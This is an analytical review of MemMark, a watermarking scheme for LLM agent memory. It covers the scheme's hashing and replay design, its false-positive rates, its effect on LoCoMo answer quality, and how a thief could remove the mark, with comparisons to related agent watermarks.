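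To recompute a shift, the verifier needs the exact original context, since changing one character gives an unrelated number. It also needs the original odds, and asking the model again can give different ones. When Huang and colleagues repeated the same ToolBench tasks, the stated odds differed slightly even at the first step, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.07. The average over all steps was 0.18 as the runs drifted apart. A small change in the odds can move a boundary past the landing point and make a genuine mark look wrong, so MemMark has to save the odds when it makes the choice.

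## How is the mark read from a recovered snapshot?

Suppose the owner obtains a copy of the memory that contains Dave's note. The note contains only one of the four descriptions the model offered. The owner can't infer the other three, or how likely each one was, from the note's text, so even with the right key they can't read the mark from the stored memories alone.

MemMark saves a sidecar beside each memory record. The sidecar holds the context, the candidates, their probabilities, the selected option, and the cryptographic data needed to detect later changes. Zhang and colleagues report verification from a snapshot alone, but that snapshot includes the sidecars. If a thief deletes them, the owner can't replay the choices to read the mark.

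Giving the model the same conversation again is a poor substitute. Huang and colleagues tested something similar by having a model reword an agent's observations in 134 ALFWorld tasks without changing any facts. The agent then chose the same action at about 49% of steps, and only 17% of the marked steps yielded the same hidden bits. That agent chose from a fixed list of actions, whereas a memory backend would also have to generate the same four sentences.

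### Sealing each decision

MemMark hashes the details of each choice to get its commitment:

$$\mathrm{cm}_t = H\big(\mathrm{ctx}_t \,\|\, H(C_t) \,\|\, H(\pi_t) \,\|\, \hat{c}_t \,\|\, \mathrm{bits}_t \,\|\, \mathrm{nonce}_t\big)$$

The double bars mean that MemMark joins the items end to end. The items are the context, hashes of the candidate set and its probabilities, the stored candidate, the payload bits it carries, and a nonce. MemMark computes the nonce, a number, from the watermark key and the context, then uses it to derive the shift around the circle. If someone later changes a weight in the sidecar from 75 to 74, the sidecar no longer gives the same commitment. An extra space would also change the commitment, so every system that handles the data must write it in exactly the same format.

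MemMark then arranges the session's commitments in a Merkle tree, in which each hash above the bottom row combines two hashes from the row below. Four records need three further hashes:

$$a = H(\mathrm{cm}_1 \,\|\, \mathrm{cm}_2), \qquad b = H(\mathrm{cm}_3 \,\|\, \mathrm{cm}_4), \qquad \mathrm{root} = H(a \,\|\, b)$$

Changing any of the four records changes the root. Suppose the owner recovers only record 3. Its sidecar includes an inclusion path, the list of hashes that connects the record to the root, here $\mathrm{cm}_4$ and $a$. The owner recomputes $\mathrm{cm}_3$ from the sidecar, combines it with $\mathrm{cm}_4$ to get $b$, combines $a$ with $b$, and compares the result with the root that MemMark signed. This check works without the other three records. Without stored paths, the owner would have to rebuild the tree from all four commitments, and losing one would make that impossible.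 The paths also stay short. A record in a session of 32 decisions needs only five hashes.

When the session ends, MemMark puts the root in a signed anchor:

$$\mathrm{hdr} = (\mathrm{agent\_id},\ \mathrm{user\_id},\ \mathrm{session\_id},\ T,\ \mathrm{root}_T,\ \mathrm{sig}_k(\mathrm{root}_T))$$

Here $T$ is the number of turns and $k$ is the owner's signing key, distinct from the watermark key $K$. In this formula, the signature covers only the root, so a thief could change the agent's name in the anchor and the signature would still pass. Signing the whole anchor would make that change detectable.

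Most of this method is standard. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) describes public logs of website certificates that let anyone audit the organisations issuing them. *MutMem* (2026), which is about authorising changes to agent memory, notes that RFC 9162 hashes records and internal nodes differently. This stops anyone from passing off a hash like $a$ as a record. The IETF draft standard *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026) builds a certificate from signatures on a log and an inclusion proof for one entry, much as MemMark combines its anchor with a path. But the draft also requires signatures from other parties who check the log. MemMark's anchor has only the owner's signature, so no outsider vouches for the anchor or its date.

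### Replaying the choice

An intact commitment shows that the record matches what somebody signed. To read the watermark, the owner also has to repeat the keyed choice.

The four descriptions of Dave's note have probabilities of 75%, 15%, 7% and 3%. On a circle of 100 points, the most likely description has points 0 to 74, the next has 75 to 89, the next 90 to 96, and the last 97 to 99. If the payload point is 50, and the watermark key and the saved context give a shift of 40, the sum is 90, so MemMark should have stored the 7% description. The replay matches if the snapshot contains that description.

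An owner who doesn't know the payload can subtract the shift instead, which leaves 50 to 56 as the possible payload points.

A match on an unlikely option is much better evidence than a match on a likely one. A wrong key would give an unrelated shift, which would select the 7% sentence only 7% of the time. If the agent had stored the 75% sentence, three out of four wrong keys would also match.

### Full log, partial log and snapshot alone

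Zhang and colleagues test three cases:

- **Full outside log:** the verifier has every commitment and the complete Merkle tree.
- **Partial outside log:** the verifier has only some of the commitments, for instance because the operator deletes old logs.
- **Snapshot only:** the verifier has no outside log and relies on the sidecars and signed anchors in the snapshot.

A commitment is a hash, so a log containing only commitments would let the verifier check a decision but not replay it. In the two cases with a log, the verification procedure also takes the stored choices, their odds and their contexts as inputs. An owner who kept all of this elsewhere could replay the choices even if the thief had deleted every sidecar. But such a log would also record what the agent wrote, so the owner could show copying just by comparing the texts.

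MemMark recovered all 40 bits from an intact snapshot, the same as with a full log. With Qwen3.6-flash on A-MEM, it did so in each of LoCoMo's ten conversations, which average about 27 sessions of 22 turns. This is a useful check that the sidecars hold everything the verifier needs, but not a hard test of the watermark, because repeating the same calculation on the same saved inputs should give the same answer.

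Results with a partial log, averaged over the three models and two backends, were roughly proportional to how much of the log survived:

| Share of log kept | Payload recovery | Approximate bits out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.08 | 3 |
| 30% | 0.29 | 12 |
| 50% | 0.51 | 20 |
| 70% | 0.71 | 28 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 36 |

Individual conversations varied. When half of the log survived, recovery with Qwen on A-MEM ranged from 0.475 to 0.70.

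This pattern suggests that each payload bit depends on about one piece of evidence in the log. If MemMark had stored every bit in two independent places, keeping half the log would recover about 75% of the payload, because both copies of a bit would be lost only a quarter of the time. Keeping 10% would recover 19%, more than twice the reported figure.

In AgentMark, Huang and colleagues use a random linear code, whose chance of recovering the full payload depends sharply on how many equations survive. Suppose an agent embeds 80 equations for a 40-bit payload and a thief destroys 40% of them. The remaining 48 recover the entire payload more than 99% of the time. If the thief destroys 60%, the remaining 32 can't single out one payload, but they narrow 1.1 trillion possibilities to 256 at best. That could still be enough for a company with 10,000 customers to identify the right one, because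 two of its assigned identifiers are very unlikely to fall in such a small set.

Whether MemMark could use this code depends on how many bits each decision can carry. If the limit is the reported 0.0478 bits, the payload fills all of the roughly 840 decisions and leaves no room for extra equations, so losing half the decisions would lose half the information under any code. But if most of the measured entropy of about 1.2 bits per decision were usable, a random 10% of the decisions could carry about 100 bits. A better code could then recover the full payload from a log that currently yields about three bits.

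### What the keyed choices add to the signature

Zhang and colleagues emphasize a comparison with a control that uses signed metadata alone. The control keeps the sidecars, commitments and signed anchors but has no payload, so its payload recovery could only be 0.00.

The control's zero doesn't show how often choices match by chance, because the verifier didn't replay the control's choices with the owner's key. If it had, some would have matched by luck, as they do with a wrong key.

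Payload recovery is also a poor way to judge a signature. The anchor identifies the agent and the user, and the signature verifies only with the owner's public key, so if the anchor is intact, the owner can recognise the snapshot without reading the payload. A 40-bit customer identifier would then repeat information already in the anchor.

The commitments further weaken the case for keyed choices. Each one includes a nonce that depends on the watermark key, so the owner can recompute the nonce and check whether the commitment matches. If nonces have a typical cryptographic length, such as 128 bits, a match with the wrong key is practically impossible. One intact record would then connect the snapshot to the watermark key more firmly than 40 payload bits would.

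The keyed choices matter mainly when the owner's signatures and commitments are gone but the rest of the sidecar survives. For example, a thief might replace the anchors, commitments and nonces and sign everything with a fresh key, but leave the contexts, candidates and odds alone. The signature would then point to the thief, but replay would still match the owner's key. This advantage over a signature is narrow, because the same thief could have deleted the whole sidecar.

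Zhang and colleagues tried nine attacks, but none re-signed the records with a new key. Re-signing both MemMark's records and the signed control's would make the comparison much fairer. The control would lose its only evidence of ownership, and MemMark's score would measure what the hidden choices contribute.

### How often would an innocent snapshot match?

The headline result for a wrong key is a payload recovery of 0.15, or 6 bits out of 40. Zhang and colleagues describe this as near the chance level, which they put at 0.25. But 0.15 is the lowest of six figures. Their robustness results give MemMark's recovery after each attack and its margin over a wrong key, and subtracting the margin gives the wrong-key recovery for each setting:

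| Model | A-MEM | Graphiti |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-pro | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| GLM-5 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3.6-flash | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Wrong-key recovery averages 0.26, close to the stated chance level, but Qwen's result is 14 of 40 bits (0.35) on both backends. Recovery can also vary within one setting, as with Qwen on A-MEM, where it ranged from 0.145 to 0.265 across conversations and averaged 0.205.

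Zhang and colleagues don't report a false-positive rate, which is how often the verifier would wrongly accept an innocent snapshot, or say how many bits must match. A rough estimate is possible if each of the 40 bits matches independently with a probability of 0.25. The chance of 14 or more matches is then

$$\sum_{i=14}^{40} \binom{40}{i}\, 0.25^{i}\, 0.75^{40-i} \approx 0.10$$

or about one in ten. Across six settings, at least one result this high is about as likely as not, so Qwen's 0.35 doesn't necessarily indicate a fault. But an owner who treated 14 matches as proof would accuse about one innocent person in ten. To bring the rate below one in a million, the owner would have to require at least 25 matches.

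This estimate depends heavily on the chance level, and 0.25 is hard to justify because a random guess at a single bit is right half the time. With a chance level of 0.5, the threshold for one false match in a million rises from 25 to 35 bits.

The stated level is one divided by the number of candidates. That would be the chance of matching a choice among four equally likely options, but MemMark's options are usually unequal. For the four descriptions of Dave's note, a wrong key would select the same sentence as the right one

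$$0.75^2 + 0.15^2 + 0.07^2 + 0.03^2 \approx 59\%$$

of the time. For a choice with entropy $H$, this probability is always at least $2^{-H}$. At an average entropy of 1.2 bits, wrong keys should therefore match at least 43% of choices.

Yet wrong-key recovery for Qwen on A-MEM was 0.492 with two candidates, 0.205 with four and 0.119 with eight, each fairly close to one divided by the number of candidates. The decisions that carried payload may have had unusually even odds, or the score may involve more than counting matching bits or choices. The published scores can't give a reliable false-positive rate until someone explains these results.

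A perfect score is convincing even if the chance level is 0.5, because all 40 independent bits would then match by chance only about once in 1.1 trillion attempts. Uncertainty about the chance level matters for damaged snapshots and partial logs. With 10% of the log, the right key recovered only 0.08 of the payload, less than a wrong key recovered from a complete snapshot. The two scores aren't comparable, because the partial log is missing most of the bits. A fair test has to try the wrong keys on the same surviving records.

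An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents*, use a test of this kind. Their method, SeqWM, marks sequences of actions. The verifier scores the sequence with the owner's key, scores the same sequence again with $M$ random keys, and calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random keys scoring at least as high}}{M + 1}$$

If the sequence is unrelated to the owner's key, that key is effectively one more random key, so it will rank in the top 1% at most 1% of the time. This holds even when somebody has deleted or altered part of the sequence, because every key is tested against the same damaged sequence. *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Rahaman, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses this calibration and has the verifier abstain when the evidence is too weak.

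The method also avoids assuming that matches are independent. An and colleagues explain that a binomial calculation like the one above usually underestimates false positives in their setting, because agents' actions depend on one another and the same context can repeat. MemMark's contexts are designed not to repeat, which should reduce the problem, but one decision can carry several bits, and those bits may match or fail together.

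Random-key calibration would take little compute for MemMark, since replay uses saved candidates and doesn't call a language model. An and colleagues used 1,000 random keys, which can't give a $p$ below about one in a thousand. Replaying 840 decisions with a million keys would take 840 million short calculations, which an ordinary computer could manage.

The signed-metadata control would be useful for testing the false-positive rate because it has complete sidecars, but the watermark key did not influence its choices. Scoring many snapshots from this control with the owner's key would show how often unwatermarked memories reach 14 or 25 matches.

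## Does the mark make the agent's memory worse?

MemMark made little measurable difference to the agent's answers on A-MEM, but probably made them worse on Graphiti. In the only Graphiti results that cover all ten test conversations, the average score fell by about 14%. The loss seems to come from prompting the model for alternatives and sometimes storing one it rated lower. There is no sign that the secret key adds to the loss.

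### The questions and the scores

The conversations come from LoCoMo and are artificial. According to *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (2026), a pipeline generated them from invented personalities and a timeline of events, and human annotators checked them for consistency. Zhang and colleagues had agents store the conversations and then answer questions about them. LoCoMo has 1,986 questions:

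- 841 single-hop questions, which need evidence from one session
- 282 multi-hop questions, which combine evidence from several sessions
- 321 temporal questions, which depend on when things happened
- 96 open-domain questions, which also need general knowledge
- 446 adversarial questions, which are misleading or have no answer in the conversation

Some studies leave out the adversarial questions. *LycheeMemory V2* (2026), for example, uses only the other 1,540, so its scores aren't directly comparable with MemMark's.

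The main score, F1, measures how well the agent's answer overlaps with a reference answer. Precision $P$ is the share of the agent's answer that appears in the reference, recall $R$ is the share of the reference that appears in the agent's answer, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

F1 compares individual words, so if the reference is "photography" and the agent answers "landscape photography", then $P = 0.5$, $R = 1$ and F1 is 0.67. A correct answer can score lower because of its phrasing, which matters for MemMark because it changes the wording of stored notes. *A Simple Yet Strong Baseline for Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (2025) supplements F1 with a language model that judges the answers, and reports the mean and spread of three judging runs. Zhang and colleagues rely on F1 and a similar word-overlap score, BLEU-1.

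LoCoMo also doesn't test for some kinds of damage. Li, Guo and colleagues argue in *Locomo-Plus* that existing benchmarks mostly test recall of surface facts, whereas a good reply often depends on a user's goals or values that no later question mentions. Rewording a note could remove a hint about those goals or values without affecting the LoCoMo scores.

Zhang and colleagues compared MemMark with four other conditions:

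- **No watermark:** the backend writes memories in its usual way.
- **Signed metadata only:** the system keeps MemMark's signed records but makes no keyed choices.
- **Random choice:** the system picks at random from the same candidates, also without the key.
- **KGMark:** an existing watermark for knowledge graphs, which they tested only on Graphiti.

### What the average hides

Averaged over three models and two backends, F1 fell from 0.2816 without a watermark to 0.2804 with MemMark. Zhang and colleagues therefore say that MemMark retains 99.6% of the original score. But F1 rose on one backend, A-MEM, from 0.3141 to 0.3255, and fell on the other, Graphiti, from 0.2490 to 0.2353.

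| Model | A-MEM, no watermark | A-MEM, MemMark | Graphiti, no watermark | Graphiti, MemMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-pro | 0.362 | 0.354 | 0.256 | 0.242 |
| GLM-5 | 0.296 | 0.318 | 0.234 | 0.219 |
| Qwen3.6-flash | 0.285 | 0.304 | 0.257 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.314 | 0.326 | 0.249 | 0.235 |

The 3.6% gain on A-MEM and the 5.5% loss on Graphiti nearly cancel out, but that doesn't help an owner who uses Graphiti, where the score fell with all three models. The gain on A-MEM is probably due to chance, since a watermark has no obvious way to improve a memory.

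These figures also seem to come from one conversation, although Zhang and colleagues state that every main configuration used the same ten conversations. Qwen's four scores in this table are identical to its scores on the first conversation alone, which has 199 questions. The other models' scores fit that conversation too. An overall score is the average of the five category scores, weighted by the number of questions in each category. With LoCoMo's full mix of questions, DeepSeek's category scores for MemMark on Graphiti would average 0.249, but the reported overall score is 0.242. A mix of 70 single-hop, 32 multi-hop, 37 temporal, 13 open-domain and 47 adversarial questions, 199 in total, gives the reported score to four decimal places. The same mix reproduces GLM-5's score.

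If so, we can learn very little from the 99.6% figure. On 199 questions, the average gain on A-MEM equals about two more perfect answers, and the average loss on Graphiti equals about three fewer.

### Ten conversations with Qwen

Zhang and colleagues give separate results for all ten conversations with one model, Qwen. They number the conversations from 0.

| Conversation | Questions | Change on A-MEM | Graphiti, no watermark | Graphiti, MemMark | Change on Graphiti |
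|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 199 | +0.019 | 0.257 | 0.245 | −0.012 |
| 1 | 105 | −0.028 | 0.388 | 0.303 | −0.084 |
| 2 | 193 | −0.004 | 0.268 | 0.274 | +0.006 |
| 3 | 260 | +0.021 | 0.257 | 0.181 | −0.076 |
| 4 | 242 | +0.014 | 0.260 | 0.162 | −0.097 |
| 5 | 158 | −0.035 | 0.255 | 0.250 | −0.005 |
| 6 | 190 | −0.012 | 0.247 | 0.259 | +0.012 |
| 7 | 239 | +0.027 | 0.216 | 0.212 | −0.004 |
| 8 | 196 | +0.024 | 0.313 | 0.252 | −0.061 |
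| 9 | 204 | +0.033 | 0.273 | 0.211 | −0.061 |
| Mean | 198.6 | +0.006 | 0.273 | 0.235 | −0.038 |

On Graphiti, the score fell in eight of the ten conversations. Five of the ten lost at least 0.06, and the other five barely changed. Conversation 4 lost the most, more than a third of its score. Conversation 0, which appears to be the source of the headline figures, was among those that barely changed.

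Qwen's score, averaged over the two backends, rose by about 1% on conversation 0 but fell by 5–6% over all ten conversations. On Graphiti, the mean fell from 0.273 to 0.235. Zhang and colleagues call this change "modest" and compare it to a mild shift on top of the ordinary variation between conversations, but the drop seems larger than that description suggests.

They don't give confidence intervals, but a rough calculation from the ten changes puts the 95% interval for the mean change at −0.068 to −0.009 on Graphiti and −0.011 to +0.023 on A-MEM. The Graphiti loss is therefore probably real, though it could be anywhere from slight to severe. A cruder test that ignores the size of each change is less conclusive, because eight or more falls in ten would happen about 5% of the time if rises and falls were equally likely. The A-MEM results are compatible with no effect, a small gain or a small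 loss.

The sample size for these calculations is the ten conversations, not the 1,986 questions, because all the questions about a conversation draw on the same memory store. One bad merge early on could make many answers wrong. Zhang and colleagues also don't report repeating the runs. Because the listed candidates can vary, a second run with the same key would store somewhat different memories and could give a different score.

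The mark may harm Graphiti's memory more because a wrong merge damages the record itself, while an unusual description in A-MEM leaves the original message intact. Graphiti also made about 1,600 write decisions in one test, nearly twice as many as A-MEM, so it had more chances for error.

### Finding the evidence

Zhang and colleagues also measured retrieval recall, the share of relevant records (those containing the evidence for an answer) that the memory search finds. They counted failed writes in the same test, which used Qwen.

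| Condition | Recall, A-MEM | Recall, Graphiti | Failed writes, A-MEM | Failed writes, Graphiti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 0.597 | 0.236 | 4 | 0 |
| Signed metadata only | 0.560 | 0.198 | 3 | 4 |
| Random choice | 0.504 | 0.176 | 2 | 1 |
| MemMark | 0.533 | 0.230 | 3 | 5 |

With MemMark, recall fell by 11% on A-MEM and by less than 3% on Graphiti, the reverse of the pattern in F1. A drop in recall on A-MEM is plausible, since rewording a note affects which questions retrieve it. But the answers didn't get worse, perhaps because the agent could often find the same fact in another note.

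This test, too, probably covers a single conversation. A-MEM writes a description for every note, so ten conversations with nearly 5,900 turns should produce thousands of wording decisions, but the MemMark run had only 465. Differences of a few hundredths in recall may therefore be noise.

Failed writes were rare everywhere. On Graphiti, they rose from zero to five out of roughly 1,600 decisions, but the count includes failures to construct a commitment, which can't happen in a system that makes no commitments.

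### The cost of the alternatives and the cost of the key

Zhang and colleagues included the random-choice condition to separate the effect of listing alternatives from that of the key. It had the lowest recall on both backends, so a system can lose recall without using a key. But random choice apparently ignores the model's weights, so a description with a weight of 3% would be as likely to be chosen as one with 75%. This would make random choice more disruptive than MemMark. Its F1 results are also inconsistent across backends. With DeepSeek, it scored 0.341 on A-MEM, below MemMark's 0.354, but 0.261 on Graphiti, above the unmarked backend.

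The signed-metadata condition is a better comparison. Its sidecars record the candidates and their odds, so it presumably asks for alternatives just as MemMark does, and it samples from those odds without the key. On Graphiti it lost about as much as MemMark:

| Model on Graphiti | No watermark | Signed metadata only | MemMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-pro | 0.256 | 0.235 | 0.242 |
| GLM-5 | 0.234 | 0.218 | 0.219 |

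The recall results are similar. MemMark's recall was 0.027 below the signed condition's on A-MEM and 0.032 above it on Graphiti, and these differences might be noise. The results fit the proof that keyed sampling preserves the stated odds. AgentMark's nearly unchanged task success also fits the proof, since the unmarked agent that Huang and colleagues tested stated its odds too.

Asking for alternatives also seems to change how the backend organises its memory. On A-MEM, link decisions rose from 90 without a watermark to 135 with signed metadata and 143 with MemMark, while update decisions fell from 284 to 251 and 237 respectively. The proof does not cover such changes, because it starts from the probabilities the model gives after MemMark has rewritten the prompt.

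The distinction matters less for an owner than for the theory, because MemMark can't use the key without alternatives to choose from, but it does matter for anyone trying to reduce the damage. A useful further control would list four options and always store the one with the highest weight. If Graphiti's score still fell, the longer prompt would be the cause. If the score recovered, the cause would be storing the model's second and third choices, and better-calibrated weights might fix the problem.

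### More candidates or more variety

Using Qwen on A-MEM, Zhang and colleagues varied the number of candidates and the temperature for listing them. They measured the changes in F1 relative to no watermark.

| Candidates | Temperature | Change in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | +0.004 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +0.009 |
| 4 | 0.7 (default) | +0.006 |
| 4 | 1.0 | −0.014 |
| 8 | 0.7 | −0.019 |

Increasing the number of candidates from four to eight raised the payload per decision by about 30%, but F1 was 0.019 below the unmarked score, a loss of about 6%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to poorer candidates entering the list. That makes sense, since few memory writes have eight equally good versions. Raising the temperature to 1.0 increased the payload per decision by only 10% and turned a small F1 gain into a loss of 0.014.

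The differences among the first three rows are too small to be meaningful, since the uncertainty at the default settings is about 0.017 either way. The two losses are more likely to be real, but neither is far outside that range. Zhang and colleagues didn't run this test on Graphiti, where it would be more useful. A Graphiti owner might do better with two candidates or a lower temperature, though the mark would then take longer to complete.

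### Tokens and delay

Zhang and colleagues don't report how many extra tokens (the word fragments providers usually charge for) or how much extra time MemMark needs, but both could be substantial. A model that returns four answers instead of one produces roughly four times as much output, though the input grows only slightly. Listing and scoring use different temperatures, which suggests a separate request for each. A-MEM normally makes two model calls per memory, or about 1,200 for an average LoCoMo conversation if every turn becomes a note. A separate scoring request for each call would double that to about 2,400.

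The delay would matter most for an agent that has to finish saving a memory before it replies. An agent that saves memories in the background could hide most of the delay. Answering questions should take about as long as before, because the backend searches only the options that MemMark selected.

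## Can a thief remove the mark?

A thief can remove MemMark's mark by deleting the sidecars, the data saved beside each memory record. The agent doesn't need them to answer questions, and without them the owner can't replay the choices unless the same data exist elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues tested nine milder attacks but not this one, and part of the payload survived all nine.

### The nine attacks

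Zhang and colleagues based the attacks on things that can happen to a memory store, such as corrections, clean-ups and poisoning. Each attack changes the saved records of past decisions.

| Group | Attack | What it does to the records |
|---|---|---|
| Edits | Manual edit | Changes the saved probabilities |
| Edits | Paraphrase | Adds a label to the saved context |
| Edits | Supersession | Names a different candidate as the selected one |
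| Edits | Relabelling | Adds a label to the selected candidate's text |
| Edits | Re-anchoring | Adds a label to the context and rotates the list of candidates |
| Deletions | Pruning | Deletes records at random |
| Deletions | Deduplication | Deletes records whose selected text repeats another's |
| Restructuring | Compaction | Removes one candidate from the list |
| Restructuring | Poisoning | Adds fabricated records |

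They ran each attack at strengths of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, which seem to be the shares of records affected. The table shows payload recovery, averaged over the three models and the attacks in each group.

| Backend | Group | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Edits | 0.896 | 0.692 | 0.472 |
| A-MEM | Deletions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A-MEM | Restructuring | 0.908 | 0.757 | 0.602 |
| Graphiti | Edits | 0.911 | 0.694 | 0.489 |
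| Graphiti | Deletions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Graphiti | Restructuring | 0.858 | 0.707 | 0.583 |

The results for edits are close to the recovery rates of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 expected if altering a record destroys the bits it carried and no others. Any change to a record breaks its hash, so the five edits are nearly the same test.

Re-anchoring on A-MEM at strength 0.5 left the lowest average recovery, 0.346, or about 14 of 40 bits. With Qwen, recovery after this attack was 0.35, the same as with a wrong key on the undamaged snapshot. But on Graphiti, re-anchoring was one of the milder edits, with recovery of 0.53, and relabelling was the worst, at 0.41. Some of these differences are probably due to chance.

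Fourteen bits could still identify a customer if the owner knew they were correct. One identifier in 16,384 matches any given 14 bits, so in a company with 10,000 customers, an average of 0.6 wrong customers would also match. The owner can be sure of bits from records whose commitments still match. If the reported score also counts bits from damaged records that matched by chance, fewer than 14 bits are certain.

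Poisoning at strength 0.5 lowered recovery to about 0.72 on A-MEM and 0.71 on Graphiti, although it only adds records and so shouldn't damage the genuine ones. The score may have dropped because the fake records were counted in the total. If the attacker adds one fake for every two genuine records, and a fifth of the fakes match by luck, the score is $(1 + 0.5 \times 0.2)/1.5 \approx 0.73$. A verifier could avoid this loss by ignoring every record that lacks a valid path to the signed root.

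### Why deletion gets a perfect score

MemMark flags a failed commitment when a record no longer matches its hash, and a missing record when something under the signed root is absent from the snapshot. In the four-record example, the path for record 3 includes the commitment for record 4, so the owner can tell that record 4 existed even if a thief has deleted it. In these tests, edits and restructuring were flagged as failed commitments, and deletions as missing records.

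Deletion scores 1.00 because Zhang and colleagues measure recovery only on the records that survive. Deleting half the records leaves the rest readable but removes roughly half the payload, as the tests with partial logs showed. Edits would also score close to 1.00 if the verifier left out edited records. Deletion and edits therefore do about the same amount of damage, despite their scores of 1.00 and 0.47.

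Neither alarm can distinguish theft from routine maintenance, since an honest owner may also prune old notes or merge duplicates. Zhang and colleagues leave that problem to future work. Both alarms also work only if some signed material survives. If the thief deletes every sidecar and anchor, the snapshot looks like one from an unmarked agent and neither alarm goes off.

MemMark uses the same record to detect tampering and to identify the owner, so an edit that triggers detection also erases part of the payload. *TrajMark* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) argues for separating the two, so that evidence of ownership survives changes even though evidence of tampering breaks at the slightest one. It watermarks the action logs of coding agents by spreading a six-bit owner identifier over small variations in how the agent reads files. To detect tampering, it inserts extra read-only actions that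 act as seals on nearby stretches of the log.

In tests with three coding agents and three models, the system recovered the correct identifier from all 27 groups of unedited logs. The seals detected between 95.5% and 100% of single edits. The verifier needs the key, the visible log and some public rules, but no sidecar. However, six bits allow only 64 identifiers, and the verifier has to combine several logs to read an identifier.

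### What the tests changed

All nine attacks alter MemMark's audit records without rewriting the memories that an agent would read. The paraphrase attack, for instance, adds a label to the saved context but doesn't change the wording of Dave's note. Relabelling and re-anchoring imitate changes to a graph, but Zhang and colleagues could run both on A-MEM, which has no graph edges, because the attacks change only the audit record.

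An owner could reverse several of these edits. If a thief has added a label to the context, the owner can remove it, hash the record again, and check that the result matches the original commitment. If the thief has named a different candidate as the selected one or rotated the list of four, the owner has only four possibilities to try. A verifier that attempted such repairs would probably score much higher on the simulated edits, but a real thief has no reason to make changes that are so easy to undo.

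Removing a watermark usually damages the thing it marks, which helps protect the watermark. The tests also leave out this trade-off. The backend doesn't use the sidecars when it searches for memories, so a thief can corrupt them without making the agent's answers worse, and has no reason to stop at half the records. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how well the agent answered questions after an attack, but for these attacks they would have found little change.

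Rewording every note might harm the mark less than deleting every sidecar, because it would leave the owner with more evidence. Suppose a thief changes the description in Dave's note but leaves its sidecar. The owner could still replay the choice from the sidecar, but could no longer show that the note contains the selected sentence, and the thief might argue that the sidecar belongs to another memory.

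### Losing the sidecars or rebuilding the memory

Deleting the sidecars takes little skill. A thief could export each note's text, time, tags and links, and import them into a fresh copy of the backend. An honest owner could lose the sidecars the same way when moving to new software. Zhang and colleagues list migration among the cases that still need study, along with attacks by someone who adapts to the watermark while keeping the memory useful.

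The marked choices are still in the memory after such an export, but the owner has no record of the alternatives to compare them with.

Rebuilding the memory also removes the choices. A-MEM notes contain the original messages, and Graphiti keeps each raw message as an episode. A thief can run those messages through an unmarked backend with a different language model, which will write new descriptions, pick new links and assign new labels. For an average LoCoMo conversation on A-MEM, this would take about 1,200 model calls. The result should be about as good as any unmarked memory. On Graphiti it could be better than the stolen one, since MemMark seems to lower answer quality there.

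Ordinary use of the copy would also gradually overwrite the marked choices in A-MEM, because each new note can lead the model to rewrite the descriptions of neighbouring notes. The older sidecars would still describe the original choices, but fewer and fewer notes would match them.

An outside log helps in some of these cases. How much it helps depends on whether it contains only commitments or the full details of each decision.

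| What the thief does | Evidence with a log of commitments | Evidence with a full outside record |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes all sidecars and anchors | None, because the hashes don't reveal the candidates or odds | Keyed choices and word-for-word matches |
| Rebuilds the memory from the original messages | None | Matching messages and dates, if the record includes them |
| Rewords the messages, then rebuilds | None | Matching facts, and perhaps dates |

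An owner with a full record hardly needs the watermark. Similarly, for action logs, Zeng and colleagues prefer signed audit logs wherever a trusted logger exists, and they designed their watermark for logs that reach the verifier unsigned.

### Marks that depend on exact context

A verifier who has only a paraphrase of the context can read little of the mark, if any. In Huang and colleagues' rewording test of AgentMark, only 17% of the marked steps gave the same hidden bits, even though the test kept the agent's earlier history the same at each step so that one changed choice couldn't lead to others. They suggest that pooling many steps could still make verification practical, because identifiers are short and agents take many steps.

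This seems too optimistic, since pooling helps only if matches are more common than chance would produce. AgentMark derives its random numbers from the context, so a reworded description should give unrelated numbers. In these tasks, the steps that carried any bits carried roughly two on average, and two random two-bit strings match a quarter of the time, so chance alone could explain the 17%. Running the same comparison with a wrong key would show whether any signal remained.

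Without the sidecar, a MemMark verifier would have to reconstruct each prompt exactly, so rewording could make verification fail. Deletion could too, because each context includes the previous decision's commitment, and one missing decision would break the chain for every decision after it. MemMark therefore depends on the sidecar for protection against both.

### Why one key cannot survive both deletion and rewriting

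*TRACE* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why a better choice of context can't solve this by itself. It considers a reseller who licenses a developer's agent and passes it off as something else. The reseller stores the log of the agent's actions for billing, and can edit it before anyone checks it for a watermark.

Suppose the watermark derives each random number from the secret key and a record's position. If the reseller deletes record 5, record 6 becomes record 5, and the verifier computes the wrong number for every later record. Deriving the numbers from the content of nearby records avoids this, because a deletion then affects only the records next to the gap. But if the reseller renames the tools and paraphrases the text, the content changes everywhere. Surviving that rewriting requires deriving the numbers from position, which fails when records are deleted.

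TRACE puts two independent marks in the same log. One mark, the selection channel, influences which action the agent takes. It uses the previous decision's recorded actions as the context, and the key gives each possible action $b$ a number $r_b$ between 0 and 1. If the agent's probability for that action is $p_b$, TRACE selects the action with the largest value of

$$r_b^{1/p_b}$$

Suppose actions A, B and C have probabilities $p_b$ of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the key gives them random numbers $r_b$ of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6. Their values $r_b^{1/p_b}$ are 0.16, 0.48 and 0.08, so the agent takes B, which has the highest. Over random keys, the agent takes each action with exactly its original probability, because $-\ln(r_b)/p_b$ behaves like a random waiting time with rate $p_b$ and the agent takes the action with the shortest wait.

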